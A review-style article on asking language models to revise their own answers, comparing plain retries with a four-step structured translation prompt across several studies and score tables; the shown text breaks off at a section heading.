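# Asking a language model to revise its own answer: when it helps, when it fails, and how it compares with structured prompting

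## What it means to ask a model to revise its own answer

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Once it has answered a question or translated a sentence, the user can ask it to try again without giving it any new information. The revised answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Researchers have studied this process since about 2023 under several names, including self-refinement, self-correction and iterative refinement. It requires no training or access to the model's internals, so anyone with a chat window can do it.

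*Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The source is a Chinese sentence about a decree in the Italian region of Campania that makes masks compulsory in indoor public places from that day on, with fines of up to 1,000 euros for offenders. The model's first translation included the phrase "indoor public places must wear masks". The researchers then sent the model the Chinese sentence and this draft, with the request "Please give me a better English translation without any explanation." The second version corrected the phrase to "masks must be worn in indoor public places", but both versions omit the source's "from now on".

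Even this bare request contained a hint, because the prompt introduced every draft in that condition with the words "Bad translation", whether the draft was good or bad. Nobody had checked the drafts for faults first, so the label gave no information about any particular draft. The request therefore still counts as self-refinement, which here means that a model revises its own earlier answer when prompted to, using only what it already has. The first answer is the output of the initial prompt, and every revision is compared with it. A plain retry is a follow-up that asks for a better version without saying what to change.

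### Where the information comes from

Published results on "self-correction" mix three quite different settings, and a good deal of the disagreement in the field comes from the mixing.

In one kind of revision, the model gets no outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction, and others now use the term too, mostly for questions with a right answer. It covers simply asking the model to try again, as well as prompts that make the model critique its answer before revising it, because even a detailed critique comes from the same model.

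External feedback is information from outside the model, such as the results of a program's tests, a page of search results, or a comment from a person or another model. A coding agent that reads an error message and patches its code is using external feedback. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that steer models through written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separate self-critique from tool-based critique because tool feedback comes from outside the model. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, asking separately when models can correct themselves unaided and when they can do so with external information. Tools have limits, since a model may receive an accurate error trace and still misidentify the cause, and many tasks have nothing to run a test on.

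Some experiments use oracle labels, which means the experimenter uses the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 got 75.9% of them right at the first attempt. Revision with oracle labels raised its accuracy to 84.3%, while two rounds of revision without them lowered it to 74.7%.

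When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, no right answer is sent back, so accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would raise accuracy under this rule. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a program that picked at random among the four remaining options would fix a quarter of the errors without changing any right answers. As Huang and colleagues point out, someone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model. Results with oracle labels are an upper limit that users cannot reach. Programming is a partial exception, since a thorough test suite works much like an answer key and the programmer may have one.

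### The procedure

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, give the procedure in a form general enough for most of the experiments in this field. Let *x* be the input, for example a source sentence, and *I(x)* the prompt that contains it. The model, with its parameters θ, assigns a probability to every possible text that could follow that prompt. The first answer is one draw from this distribution:

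$$y^{(1)} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid I(x))$$

Every later answer is a draw given the prompt, all earlier answers and the follow-up *I*:

$$y^{(t)} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid I(x),\; y^{(1)},\; I,\; y^{(2)},\; I,\; \ldots,\; y^{(t-1)},\; I)$$

In their experiments, *I* is always the same sentence: "Please translate again for a better version." A round is one model call that produces a full answer, so the first answer is round 1 and the first revision is round 2. A call that produces only a critique adds to the cost but doesn't count as a round.

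The parameters θ are the same in both formulas. Only the text to the right of the bar changes, so any gain from self-refinement must come from that change. Revision also differs from drawing several answers independently, because independent draws all come from the first formula and none affects the next. If the model always picks the most probable next word, independent draws would all be identical, but a follow-up could still produce something new because the model is continuing a different text.

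The user has to decide what the follow-up says, how much history stays in the conversation, how many rounds to run and which answer to keep.

A request to revise can be anything from a single sentence to a page of instructions. In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) repeat the source text in each request and ask for another translation "to make it better". In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare five approaches on literary texts, with models up to GPT-5.2. The approaches are a general request for improvement, a request that names the type of error to look for, a request to list errors before revising, a request that withholds the source text, and a chain of four prompts. For reasoning problems, Huang and colleagues first ask the model to review its answer, and one of their prompts begins "Assume that this answer could be either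 correct or incorrect."

The second formula keeps the whole conversation, but a user can trim it. Wu, Troshin and colleagues also tested a sliding window that holds the first translation and only the few most recent ones. Chen and colleagues dropped the conversation entirely and pasted the source and the latest draft into a fresh prompt, so that nothing in it would show that the model had written the draft.

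The number of rounds varies a lot between studies. Chen and colleagues allow at most four revisions, and Wu, Aycock and Monz stop after three, while *Ladders in Chaos* runs to thirty rounds. Huang and colleagues allow at most two corrections and let the model either keep or change its earlier answer.

The obvious choice after several revisions is to keep the last answer. Alternatively, a separate program can score all the answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they reported, for each prompt, the iteration with the highest automatic quality score. The scorer is a second model with its own training, so part of any gain from "refinement" then comes from the scorer, not the revising model.

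### Three neighbouring techniques

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues made popular in 2022, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In self-refinement, the extra text comes after a complete answer.

Structured prompting divides the work into a fixed series of prompts, each with its own task. The leading example in translation is a 2024 method by Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues, modelled on how human translators work. The model researches the difficulties of the text (a step called decomposition), writes a draft, refines it and proofreads the result. In the notation above, the draft is a draw given the source, the instructions and the model's own analysis of the source. Briakou and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results with this method on WMT24, the 2024 test set of the main machine translation conference. But two of the four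 steps are revisions, so a good final score does not show that the initial analysis improved the translation.

Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought by default, often checking and revising their answers along the way. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. Such a model may already have revised its answer several times before the user sees anything, which makes it harder to test the effect of asking for another revision. Wu, Troshin and colleagues avoided this overlap by instructing their models to output only the translation, without showing any reasoning.

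### Self-Refine

Work on automatic post-editing, the revision of machine output by software, predates large language models and goes back to at least 1994. Later neural systems learned from machine translations that people had corrected. As Chen and colleagues note, these people were usually told to leave style alone, so the systems had little chance to learn how to fix an awkward sentence. A large language model can rewrite the whole text without such examples.

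Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, gave the current research much of its vocabulary. A single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met or the budget runs out. Tayal and colleagues trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model evaluates outputs against a list of written principles.

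Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks, from dialogue and code to mathematical reasoning. They reported that it beat the direct output of models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 40 percentage points, and that it improved code generation with Codex, an OpenAI programming model, by up to 13 points. One of the larger gains, from 44 to 67, came on a task that asks for text containing every word on a long list. It took seven model calls instead of one, and Huang and colleagues later traced the gain to a weak initial prompt. These results did a lot to spread the belief that models can often improve their own work when asked.

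### Why not the right answer first?

Huang and colleagues raise the obvious objection: if a model can correct itself, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?"

Their informal explanation is that if the model is well trained and the initial prompt is well designed, the first answer should already be about the best the model can do with that prompt. On a reasoning problem, a follow-up makes the prompt longer without adding facts about the problem, and the extra words may lead the model to change an answer that was fine.

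Asking a model to revise its answer assumes that it can improve on its first attempt. The first answer is a single sample, written from left to right, and may not be the best the model could produce. People often spot mistakes in a finished draft that they could not avoid while writing it, and a model might do the same, but this has to be tested. On a question with one right answer, revision improves accuracy only if the model changes wrong answers to right ones more often than right answers to wrong ones, which requires some ability to tell the two apart.

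A sentence can have many acceptable translations of varying quality, so a model's second translation can read better than its first even if the first contained no errors. This is one reason to treat the objection as serious for arithmetic but much less decisive for prose. It also means that the evidence on translation depends heavily on how researchers measure quality.

### What the translation scores measure

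For a long time the standard measure was BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. It is poorly suited to judging revisions. In the Campania example, the faulty first translation shares the phrases "must wear masks" and "can be fined up to" with the reference, but the corrected translation contains neither.

The newer scores are neural networks trained on human judgments of translation quality. They can give credit for a good sentence that shares few words with the reference. Four of them recur in the experiments on translating again:

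| Score | What it uses | Better is | Average for single segments | Average for short documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | source, translation and human reference | higher | 83.11 | 81.67 |
| CometKiwi | source and translation only | higher | 69.49 | 66.06 |
| XCOMET | also detects individual errors | higher | 79.53 | 55.50 |
| MetricX | with or without a reference, depending on the version | lower | 3.27 | 7.93 |

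Wu, Aycock and Monz measured these averages on first translations from English into eight languages by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The averages give a rough sense of typical scores on each scale. Scores can't be compared across the two scales, so a 69 on CometKiwi is not necessarily worse than an 83 on COMET-22.

CometKiwi doesn't need a reference translation, so it can score translations of text that no human has translated. Researchers therefore also use it to choose among a model's attempts. COMET-22 needs a human translation to compare with, so it can be used only on test sets.

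The last two columns use the same English material, once in single segments and once joined into passages of at most 150 words. In the joined passages, XCOMET drops by 24 points and MetricX more than doubles, while COMET-22 barely changes. This is probably because a longer passage has room for more errors, which affects some scores more than others, and not because the model became so much worse at translating. Tan and colleagues add that most trained scores were built for single sentences and do not explicitly model context across a long text. Two methods can therefore be compared only with the same score and on texts of the same length, and even then the comparison is least reliable for long documents.

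## Translating again, compared with a four-step translation prompt

In *Translating Step-by-Step*, Briakou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested their four-step prompt on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported much better scores than with a direct request for a translation. A year later, Wu, Aycock and Monz compared the four prompts with simply asking the model to translate again. They argued that most of the benefit comes from revising and very little from preparing. Their study is the most direct test so far of structured prompting against a plain retry, but its results differ between the two models they used, and the main claim in their abstract fits only one of the models.

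### The four prompts

The research prompt shows the model the source text and asks for "a comprehensive translation plan". In practice the plan covers only idiomatic expressions that the model could not translate word for word. The drafting prompt repeats the source and asks for a translation that stays close to it, with nothing added or left out. The refinement prompt asks for "micro-level improvements that improve the draft's fluency".

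These three prompts share one conversation. The proofreading prompt starts a new one, because studies of human translators suggest that people proofread better after a break. This prompt contains the source, the draft and the refined version. The model has to check grammar, spelling, punctuation, terminology and fluency, and confirm that the translation keeps the meaning and style of the original.

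So the decomposition is mostly a list of difficult phrases with comments, though the list can be useful. Briakou and colleagues give the example of a social media post about sculpting miniature figures, in which the writer redid a head and "cheeked up" the figure. In the research step, the model correctly explained the phrase as making the cheeks fuller, and its Chinese draft used that meaning. The direct translation said the figure was blushing, and the human reference translation mistranslated the phrase as one about talking nonsense.

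In the same step, the model also flagged problems that did not exist. It marked "a bit dazed" as a phrase to avoid translating literally, though a literal Chinese translation works. Where another writer compared a modelling putty to bubble gum, it suggested adapting the comparison in case Chinese readers did not know bubble gum's texture.

### What Gemini 1.5 Pro gained

Briakou and colleagues developed the prompts on texts from the 2023 machine translation conference (WMT23) and tested them on the WMT24 texts, translating from English into nine languages. The test documents averaged 130 words, and none was longer than 250 because the scoring models cut off longer input, though the paper's title describes them as "long-form". They scored the translations with MetricX, on which lower scores are better.

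| Stage | MetricX with a reference | MetricX without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 3.04 | 2.51 |
| Research and draft | 2.58 | 2.23 |
| Refinement | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| Proofreading | 2.20 | 1.72 |

The scores improved in every language, most on social media posts and least on transcribed speech. The claim to state-of-the-art results is based on a narrower comparison with Unbabel-Tower70B, the top system in the early automatic ranking for WMT24. The four-step prompt was statistically tied with that system in German and Chinese and clearly better in Japanese.

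The most informative numbers come from an experiment on the 2023 texts, where Briakou and colleagues removed steps one at a time. These are averages over seven languages, again on MetricX with a reference:

| Steps used | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 3.25 |
| Drafting prompt alone | 3.22 |
| Direct translation, then refinement | 2.54 |
| Draft, then refinement | 2.47 |
| Research, then draft | 2.64 |
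| Research, draft, refinement | 2.16 |
| All four steps | 2.06 |

Asking the model once to polish its direct translation produces about 60% of the total improvement (0.71 of 1.19 points), or about 70% as measured by the reference-free version of MetricX. This was already strong evidence for a simple second pass, although the paper presents the polishing step as one part of a larger method.

Adding research while keeping the drafting and refinement prompts fixed also improves the score, from 2.47 to 2.16 (lower is better). But the version with research uses three model calls instead of two. Briakou and colleagues didn't test using the third call for another revision, so their experiment doesn't show whether analysing the text beats revising the translation again.

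They also acknowledge that they tested one model, used one family of scores and had no human raters beyond one author's reading of a small Chinese sample. They report ChrF too, a score similar to BLEU that counts shared character sequences instead of words. On WMT24 it fell from 56.42 for the direct translation to 53.65 after proofreading. They expected this because such scores penalise freer wording. That explanation is fair, but it means their case depends entirely on MetricX.

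### Four calls each

Wu and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-4o-mini and on Gemini-2.0-Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model. They translated from English into Czech, German, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Their texts come from WMT24++, an extended edition of WMT24 in which professional translators corrected the human translations. The researchers used 960 short segments, which they also joined into 221 documents of at most 150 words each.

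Each method gets four model calls. The plain retry produces a translation with each call, while the four-step prompt uses its first call for research and produces only three translations. Wu and colleagues changed one detail of the original four-step method by keeping the proofreading step in the same conversation, so that both methods always had the full history.

In the tables below, each cell gives the plain retry first and the four-step prompt second. The numbers are averages over the eight languages. Higher is better, except for MetricX.

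**GPT-4o-mini**

| Texts | Call | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1 | 83.11 / – | 69.49 / – | 79.53 / – | 3.27 / – |
| | 2 | 84.16 / 83.20 | 71.15 / 69.58 | 82.35 / 80.07 | 2.70 / 3.11 |
| | 3 | 84.19 / 83.91 | 71.47 / 70.74 | 82.79 / 81.78 | 2.59 / 2.80 |
| | 4 | 84.15 / 84.09 | 71.48 / 70.92 | 83.00 / 82.04 | 2.54 / 2.75 |
| Documents | 1 | 81.67 / – | 66.06 / – | 55.50 / – | 7.93 / – |
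| | 2 | 83.76 / 81.86 | 67.91 / 65.73 | 60.12 / 56.22 | 6.58 / 7.62 |
| | 3 | 84.14 / 83.33 | 68.09 / 67.59 | 60.87 / 59.36 | 6.27 / 6.86 |
| | 4 | 84.19 / 83.52 | 68.16 / 67.79 | 61.19 / 59.91 | 6.22 / 6.69 |

With GPT-4o-mini, one retry, which takes two calls, beats the complete four-step prompt on all four scores and at both lengths, but the margins are small. On segments, COMET-22 rises from 83.11 to 84.16 after one retry and to 84.09 after the four structured steps. The table has no confidence intervals, and one retry is ahead in only five of the eight languages (the four-step prompt wins in German, French and Hebrew), so it is safer to say that two calls did as well as four. When both methods use four calls, retrying leads by more on most of the scores.

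**Gemini-2.0-Flash**

| Texts | Call | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1 | 84.44 / – | 70.69 / – | 82.52 / – | 2.78 / – |
| | 2 | 84.32 / 84.06 | 70.99 / 70.65 | 83.67 / 82.43 | 2.33 / 2.77 |
| | 3 | 83.89 / 84.25 | 70.68 / 71.02 | 83.31 / 83.53 | 2.32 / 2.37 |
| | 4 | 83.46 / 84.32 | 70.37 / 71.11 | 82.96 / 83.75 | 2.33 / 2.30 |
| Documents | 1 | 83.35 / – | 67.41 / – | 61.02 / – | 6.78 / – |
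| | 2 | 84.89 / 83.56 | 67.71 / 67.94 | 63.48 / 61.50 | 5.47 / 6.56 |
| | 3 | 84.70 / 84.78 | 67.13 / 67.82 | 62.56 / 63.55 | 5.49 / 5.50 |
| | 4 | 84.67 / 84.93 | 66.93 / 67.83 | 62.09 / 64.01 | 5.48 / 5.37 |

The results for Gemini are nearly the reverse. After four calls, the four-step prompt is ahead on every score at both lengths. Compared with a single retry, it is ahead on seven of the eight averages and tied on the other. These margins are also small. On documents, the four-step prompt scores 84.93 on COMET-22, while one retry scores 84.89 with half the calls.

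The two methods differ most in how the scores change from call to call. Gemini's translations improve with the first retry and mostly get worse after that, while with the four-step prompt they mostly keep improving. A user who kept asking Gemini to translate again would have ended up with worse translations than one who stopped after a single retry.

### When the scores disagree

Whether retrying appears to help on Gemini's segments depends on the score used. COMET-22 falls with every retry, from 84.44 to 84.32, 83.89 and 83.46, which on its own suggests that retrying does harm from the start. MetricX shows a solid, lasting gain, improving from 2.78 to 2.33 at the first retry and then staying there. CometKiwi and XCOMET rise once and then fall.

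The two metrics disagree in more than one language. In French, COMET-22 drops from 82.37 to 80.59 over the three retries while MetricX improves from 2.63 to 2.20, and Czech follows the same pattern.

The choice of score also affects the results for the four-step prompt. On short segments, Gemini's first translation has a COMET-22 score of 84.44, higher than any of the three retries or any stage of the four-step prompt. On MetricX, the four steps bring a clear improvement, from 2.78 to 2.30. Briakou and colleagues based their case on MetricX, and might have found no gain on short segments if they had used COMET-22. On documents, both kinds of revision improve both scores.

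### Which general claims hold

Wu and colleagues' best-supported claim is that revision contributes more than decomposition. With two calls, a user can either analyse and then translate, or translate and then retry. The tables allow 16 comparisons between these options (two models, two lengths, four scores), and retrying does better in 15. The exception is the CometKiwi score for Gemini's document translations.

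Still, the draft that follows the analysis scores better than a direct translation in 12 of the 16 comparisons, usually by very little. The effect is most consistent on Gemini's documents, where all four scores improve. This fits Briakou and colleagues' report that their method became more effective when they moved from segments to documents.

The sizes of the improvements match less well. In the original WMT24 results, research and drafting account for more than half of the total MetricX improvement, even when Briakou and colleagues limit the texts to 150 words. On Gemini-2.0-Flash's documents, the share is about 16% (0.22 of 1.41 points). Text length can't explain the difference. The model, the set of languages, and the size of the MetricX scorer all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which of these matters.

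The abstract also says that translating again "yields even better results" than step-by-step prompting. That is true for GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini, at least when the comparison is with the finished four-step translation. The conclusion's wording, "comparable to, or even exceeding", is more careful and fits both models.

Gemini's results mostly support another claim, that a single revision gives the best results, but GPT-4o-mini's do not. On documents, all four of GPT-4o-mini's scores are best at the fourth call. Still, most of the improvement comes early, with XCOMET rising by 4.62 points at the first retry and by 1.07 over the next two combined. The claim in Wu and colleagues' appendix that refinement consistently improves on direct translation is too strong, because Gemini's segments are an exception on COMET-22.

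Finally, the published abstract infers that the best strategies for humans and language models differ. The abstract of Wu and colleagues' June 2025 preprint was more cautious: it said the analysis "does not rule out the role of reasoning" and left the contrast with humans to the paper's conclusion. The experiments show that one form of preparation helps two models very little. They involved no human translators, so the claim that it helps people more comes from outside the experiments.

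### The methods differ in more than the analysis

The comparison doesn't test decomposition alone, because the two methods differ in the wording of their prompts as well as in whether they include the analysis. The retry prompt repeats the source text and asks for a better version, which lets the model change anything. The structured refinement prompt asks only for small edits to fluency and doesn't repeat the source, which the model can see only further up in the conversation. The drafting prompts also differ, since the structured one requires the translation to stay close to the source.

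GPT-4o-mini's first retry scores 84.16 on COMET-22, and its structured refinement scores 83.91. The difference could equally be due to the missing analysis, the broader request, or the source text being placed directly before the new translation. The wording might also explain Gemini's pattern, because a model that may change everything at each round has more chances to spoil a good translation than one limited to small edits. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

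A cleaner design would use the same drafting and retry prompts in both versions, add the analysis to only one, and give the other an extra retry so that both make the same number of calls. The two closest experiments don't control for both the wording and the number of calls. The step-removal experiment by Briakou and colleagues comes closest to matching the wording, and it favours research. Wu and colleagues come closest to matching the number of calls, and their results mostly favour revision.

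Both studies also test a narrow kind of analysis, because the research prompt asks only about idioms. Wu and colleagues suggest that deciding in advance how to translate names and terms might help keep a text of many paragraphs consistent, but their 150-word documents are too short to show such a benefit.

### Tracing changes back to the analysis

The analysis may add so little on average because the model doesn't use it. Wu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, using GPT-4o-mini's translations. For each source text, they gave GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, the analysis, the draft written after it, and the direct translation written without it. GPT-4o listed the main differences between the two translations, decided which of them the analysis addressed, explicitly or implicitly, and counted the matches for each translation.

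The direct translation serves as a baseline because it was written without the analysis, so any match between the two must be a coincidence. Wu and colleagues call a draft faithful to the analysis if it has more matches than the direct translation, neutral if the counts are equal, and unfaithful if it has fewer. They then sorted the drafts by COMET score into those more than 0.5 points better than the direct translation, those more than 0.5 points worse, and those in between.

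Faithful drafts far outnumbered unfaithful ones in all eight languages, so the model was using the analysis. But faithful drafts were about as common among the worse drafts as among the better ones, which means that following the analysis helped about as often as it hurt.

Wu and colleagues tentatively blame errors in the analysis that carry over into the draft. The worked example in their paper makes this plausible. The English sentence describes Amsterdam as having hundreds of beautiful canals, millions of bicycles, stunning summers and disgusting winters. The research step listed "hundreds of", "stunning summers" and "disgusting winters" as idiomatic or culturally specific, although none of them is an idiom. The Chinese draft used the suggested wording for the first two.

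Both first translations had dropped the word "beautiful", which was not in the analysis. The first retry restored it, but the structured refinement did not. Both revisions also introduced an error by translating the millions of bicycles with a Chinese expression for "thousands upon thousands". One sentence can't establish average performance, but it shows how a list of supposedly difficult phrases can draw attention away from an ordinary omission.

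The experiment relies on only one judge, which has to decide whether a difference is "implicitly" present in an analysis. It also sorts whole translations by score, so it can't show whether a particular change traced to the analysis made a translation better or worse. The evidence that the model uses the analysis is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why the analysis doesn't help.

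### Later comparisons

The closest follow-up, by Tan and colleagues, used literary texts in chunks of up to about 2,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the translations, marking errors one sentence at a time with access to the full document. Minor, major and critical errors count for 1, 3 and 5 points, and the score is 100 minus the error points per thousand tokens.

They report that a general request to improve the translation beat the four-step prompt on every model. In that comparison the general request went through the document one segment at a time, for four rounds, which takes far more calls than four. They also ran it on whole documents. The table sets both versions beside the four-step prompt for seven of their models:

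| Model | Direct translation | Research and draft | All four steps | One retry, whole document | Four retries, by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.5 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 70.5 |
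| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

Retrying segment by segment beats the four-step prompt on all seven models. A single retry of the whole document beats it on three and loses on four, perhaps partly because many models barely edit a long document when asked to improve all of it at once. GPT-4o changed only about 1% of its words. The effect of the analysis step is as erratic here as in the earlier tables, and the draft that follows it is better than a direct translation on four models and worse on three. Professional translators judged the four-step prompt more harshly, rating its output below the unrevised first translation for all four models they assessed.

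*Remedy-R* (2025), by Shaomu Tan, Christof Monz and others, also compares the two methods. The paper presents a model trained to evaluate translations, and tests revision guided by that model's written critiques against translating again and the four-step prompt. The guided revision, which used a much smaller model, roughly matched the four-step prompt on GPT-4o-mini's translations. It achieved about half the gain of Gemini's own revisions on Gemini-2.0-Flash's translations.

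A separate test in the same paper measures how much a trained critic adds to a plain second pass. When three Qwen2.5 models revised their own translations unaided, their XCOMET scores rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points. With the critic's feedback, they rose by 1.6, 3.4 and 2.3. That is a good improvement, but the critic had been trained on about 60,000 pairs of translations ranked by human scores, so this is external feedback rather than self-refinement.

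None of these follow-ups is fully independent of the original study. Monz co-wrote both *Remedy-R* and the retry paper. Shaomu Tan, first author on both later papers, is at the University of Amsterdam, where Wu and colleagues also work. A replication by a group with no stake in either method would be useful.

Other researchers have built more structured systems, which divide the work among several "agents" (usually the same model under different prompts). *TACTIC* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six. One writes a literal, a sense-for-sense and a free translation, another merges them, and two more evaluate and score the result. If the score is too low, a research agent and a context agent supply background information and the process starts again.

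With DeepSeek-V3, the system raised the XCOMET score on WMT24 from 84.71 to 86.95 for translation out of English. Li and colleagues compare it with direct translation, with and without examples in the prompt, but not with a plain retry, so their results don't show how much of the gain a retry would have brought.

Their test of the components suggests it might have been a good trade-off. For translation out of English, the direct version scored 93.30 on XCOMET. Adding only the loop of evaluation and revision raised that to 94.35, and the full system reached 94.53. The research and context agents contributed 0.11 of the gain. For translation into English, the loop alone added almost nothing, and the full system added only 0.40. Outside translation, *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) ran the missing comparison and found that two calls beat a fixed five-role pipeline on mathematics problems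 with a small Qwen model.

Developers still use structured steps, but not always those in the four-step prompt. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes a translation model that skips long reasoning to run faster. When quality matters more, the model drafts a translation, marks the errors, and then corrects them. This sequence has no research step before the draft, and the model does its analysis on the draft itself.

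## Why a second translation improves, and what it can lose

If revising accounts for most of the improvement from the four-step prompt, it would help to know what a revision changes. Chen and colleagues studied this early on, using GPT-3.5 and 200 test sentences for each of seven language pairs. The revised translations shared fewer words with the human references than the first ones did, but native speakers mostly found them better written.

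The researchers also tested a neutral request that labeled the draft "Translation" instead of "Bad translation". They also tried replacing the draft with a random sentence in the target language, and having the model paraphrase its draft without seeing the source. Each cell below gives BLEU, then a COMET score that uses the human reference, multiplied by 100. Higher is better on both.

| Prompt | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
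|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | 30.90 / 86.06 | 25.39 / 84.27 | 25.64 / 81.99 | 29.28 / 83.00 |
| Revise a "Translation" | 23.14 / 85.25 | 22.35 / 84.78 | 20.26 / 81.56 | 28.26 / 84.17 |
| Revise a "Bad translation" | 22.88 / 84.52 | 22.54 / 82.11 | 24.81 / 85.38 | 29.28 / 83.95 |
| Start from a random sentence | 18.83 / 77.77 | 19.36 / 79.06 | 24.24 / 83.23 | 25.71 / 81.26 |
| Paraphrase without the source | 11.01 / 80.44 | 13.60 / 81.97 | 12.76 / 79.31 | 21.95 / 81.44 |

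The revised scores come from the best-scoring round, so they probably overstate the benefit of revision a little. From German to English, the neutral request lowers the BLEU score by a quarter but the COMET score by less than one point. At least one of the two requests improves on the first translation's COMET score in three of the four directions, but neither does so reliably. Calling the draft bad raises the score by 3.4 points from Chinese to English and lowers it by 2.2 from English to German.

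The human ratings are more informative. Native speakers compared 50 pairs of translations in each of these four directions, without seeing the source text, and picked the more fluent and natural translation from each pair. They chose the first revision 95 times and the original translation 57 times, with 48 ties. They also preferred the revision to the professional reference for translations into English, by 75 to 20, but preferred the reference for translations out of English, by 44 to 24.

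One German sentence describes a 17-year-old who fled the scene. GPT-3.5 first translated part of it as "his personal information was later determined", then revised this to "his personal details could later be identified". The first version has no serious errors, but the second sounds more like English.

Bilingual raters who could see the source also judged overall quality, though only for translations between English and Chinese. They preferred the revision in 26 pairs and the first translation in 18, and called the other 56 ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the result is only weak evidence that revision made the translations more faithful, though it is decent evidence that revision did no great harm.

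### Keeping the source and the draft in view

When a model rewrites a translation without seeing the source, the text drifts from the original. BLEU drops sharply in the paraphrasing rows of the table, and Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all cases the scores kept falling with each round. Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on literary texts with DeepSeek-V3, scoring accuracy and fluency separately. Rewriting without the source improved fluency by 2.0 points but cut accuracy by 3.8, even though the prompt included an instruction not to change the meaning. When the same model could see the source, fluency rose by 2.6 points and accuracy fell by only 0.2.

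A model can polish a translation quite well without access to the source text. The source mainly keeps the polishing from changing the meaning. Other models in the study showed much the same pattern. When Tan and colleagues had people compare versions side by side, 98% preferred the revision for fluency, but preferences on faithfulness were far more mixed.

The evidence that the first draft has to be reasonable is mixed. When GPT-3.5 started from a random sentence, its COMET scores began low and rose over the rounds, but in three of the four directions they ended below the score for translating once. From Chinese to English, however, the random start ended with a higher score than both the first translation and the neutral revision, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' remark that it never caught up.

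GPT-3.5 also revised German-to-English translations by other systems and by a human translator. On the reference-free COMET score, the seven sets of translations ranged from 0.098 to 0.115 before revision and from 0.108 to 0.112 after revision with the neutral prompt. The lowest-scoring set gained the most, while the two highest-scoring sets, from Facebook and Huawei, lost a little.

That narrowing suggests the result depends more on the reviser than on the draft. Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by pairing translators and revisers of different strengths. The reviser's ability limited how good the result could be, although a poor first draft still made it worse. The edits also didn't cluster where the model's confidence in its wording was lowest, as they would if revision worked by finding mistakes. Tan and colleagues think a reviser moves a text toward what it would have written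 itself.

This leaves the question of why a model would write something different, and better, when it revises its own draft.

### Translating from left to right

Wu, Troshin and colleagues suggest in *Ladders in Chaos* that the first translation suffers from the order in which the model has to write it.

Suppose a model is translating a text of two sentences. It reads both before it starts, but it writes the translation one word at a time, and each word can depend only on the source and the words already written. The model can therefore fit the terms, pronouns and tone of the second sentence to its translation of the first, but it has to translate the first before any translation of the second exists.

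Asking for another translation removes this disadvantage. The complete first version is now part of the conversation, so the model can use its translation of the later sentences when it rewrites the opening one. On this account, the extra text is enough to improve the translation, even if the model doesn't detect any error.

To test the idea, Wu, Troshin and colleagues split documents into overlapping pairs of sentences. A document with five sentences gives the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, so sentences 2, 3 and 4 each appear once as the first sentence of a pair and once as the second. The researchers scored only sentences that appear in both positions, so that neither position could have easier sentences than the other.

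They built 633 such pairs and had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, translate them from English into Chinese, Russian and Dutch. In the first round, the same sentences got clearly lower COMET scores in the leading position than in the trailing one. In the second round, the leading sentences roughly caught up.

This result shows that a second round removes the leading sentences' handicap, but it doesn't show that the later text is the cause. The leading sentences started lower and had more room to improve, so any kind of revision might have narrowed the gap. A better control would be to show the model either a draft of the trailing sentence alone or a full draft of some unrelated text, then ask it to translate the leading sentence again.

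The test also cannot measure how much of the ordinary gain the account explains. In the main experiments the model translates each segment separately, and many segments are single sentences. In those, the handicap would have to operate between the beginning and end of one sentence, which nobody measured. Any improvement in trailing sentences would also need an at least partly different explanation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues claim to explain only part of the gain.

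The account fits some of the other evidence. GPT-3.5 began badly when it was given a random sentence in place of a draft, which left it no useful text to look ahead to. The account would also explain why the benefit comes early. The model first has a complete draft to look at in the second round, and a third round only gives it another draft.

### How quickly the gain runs out

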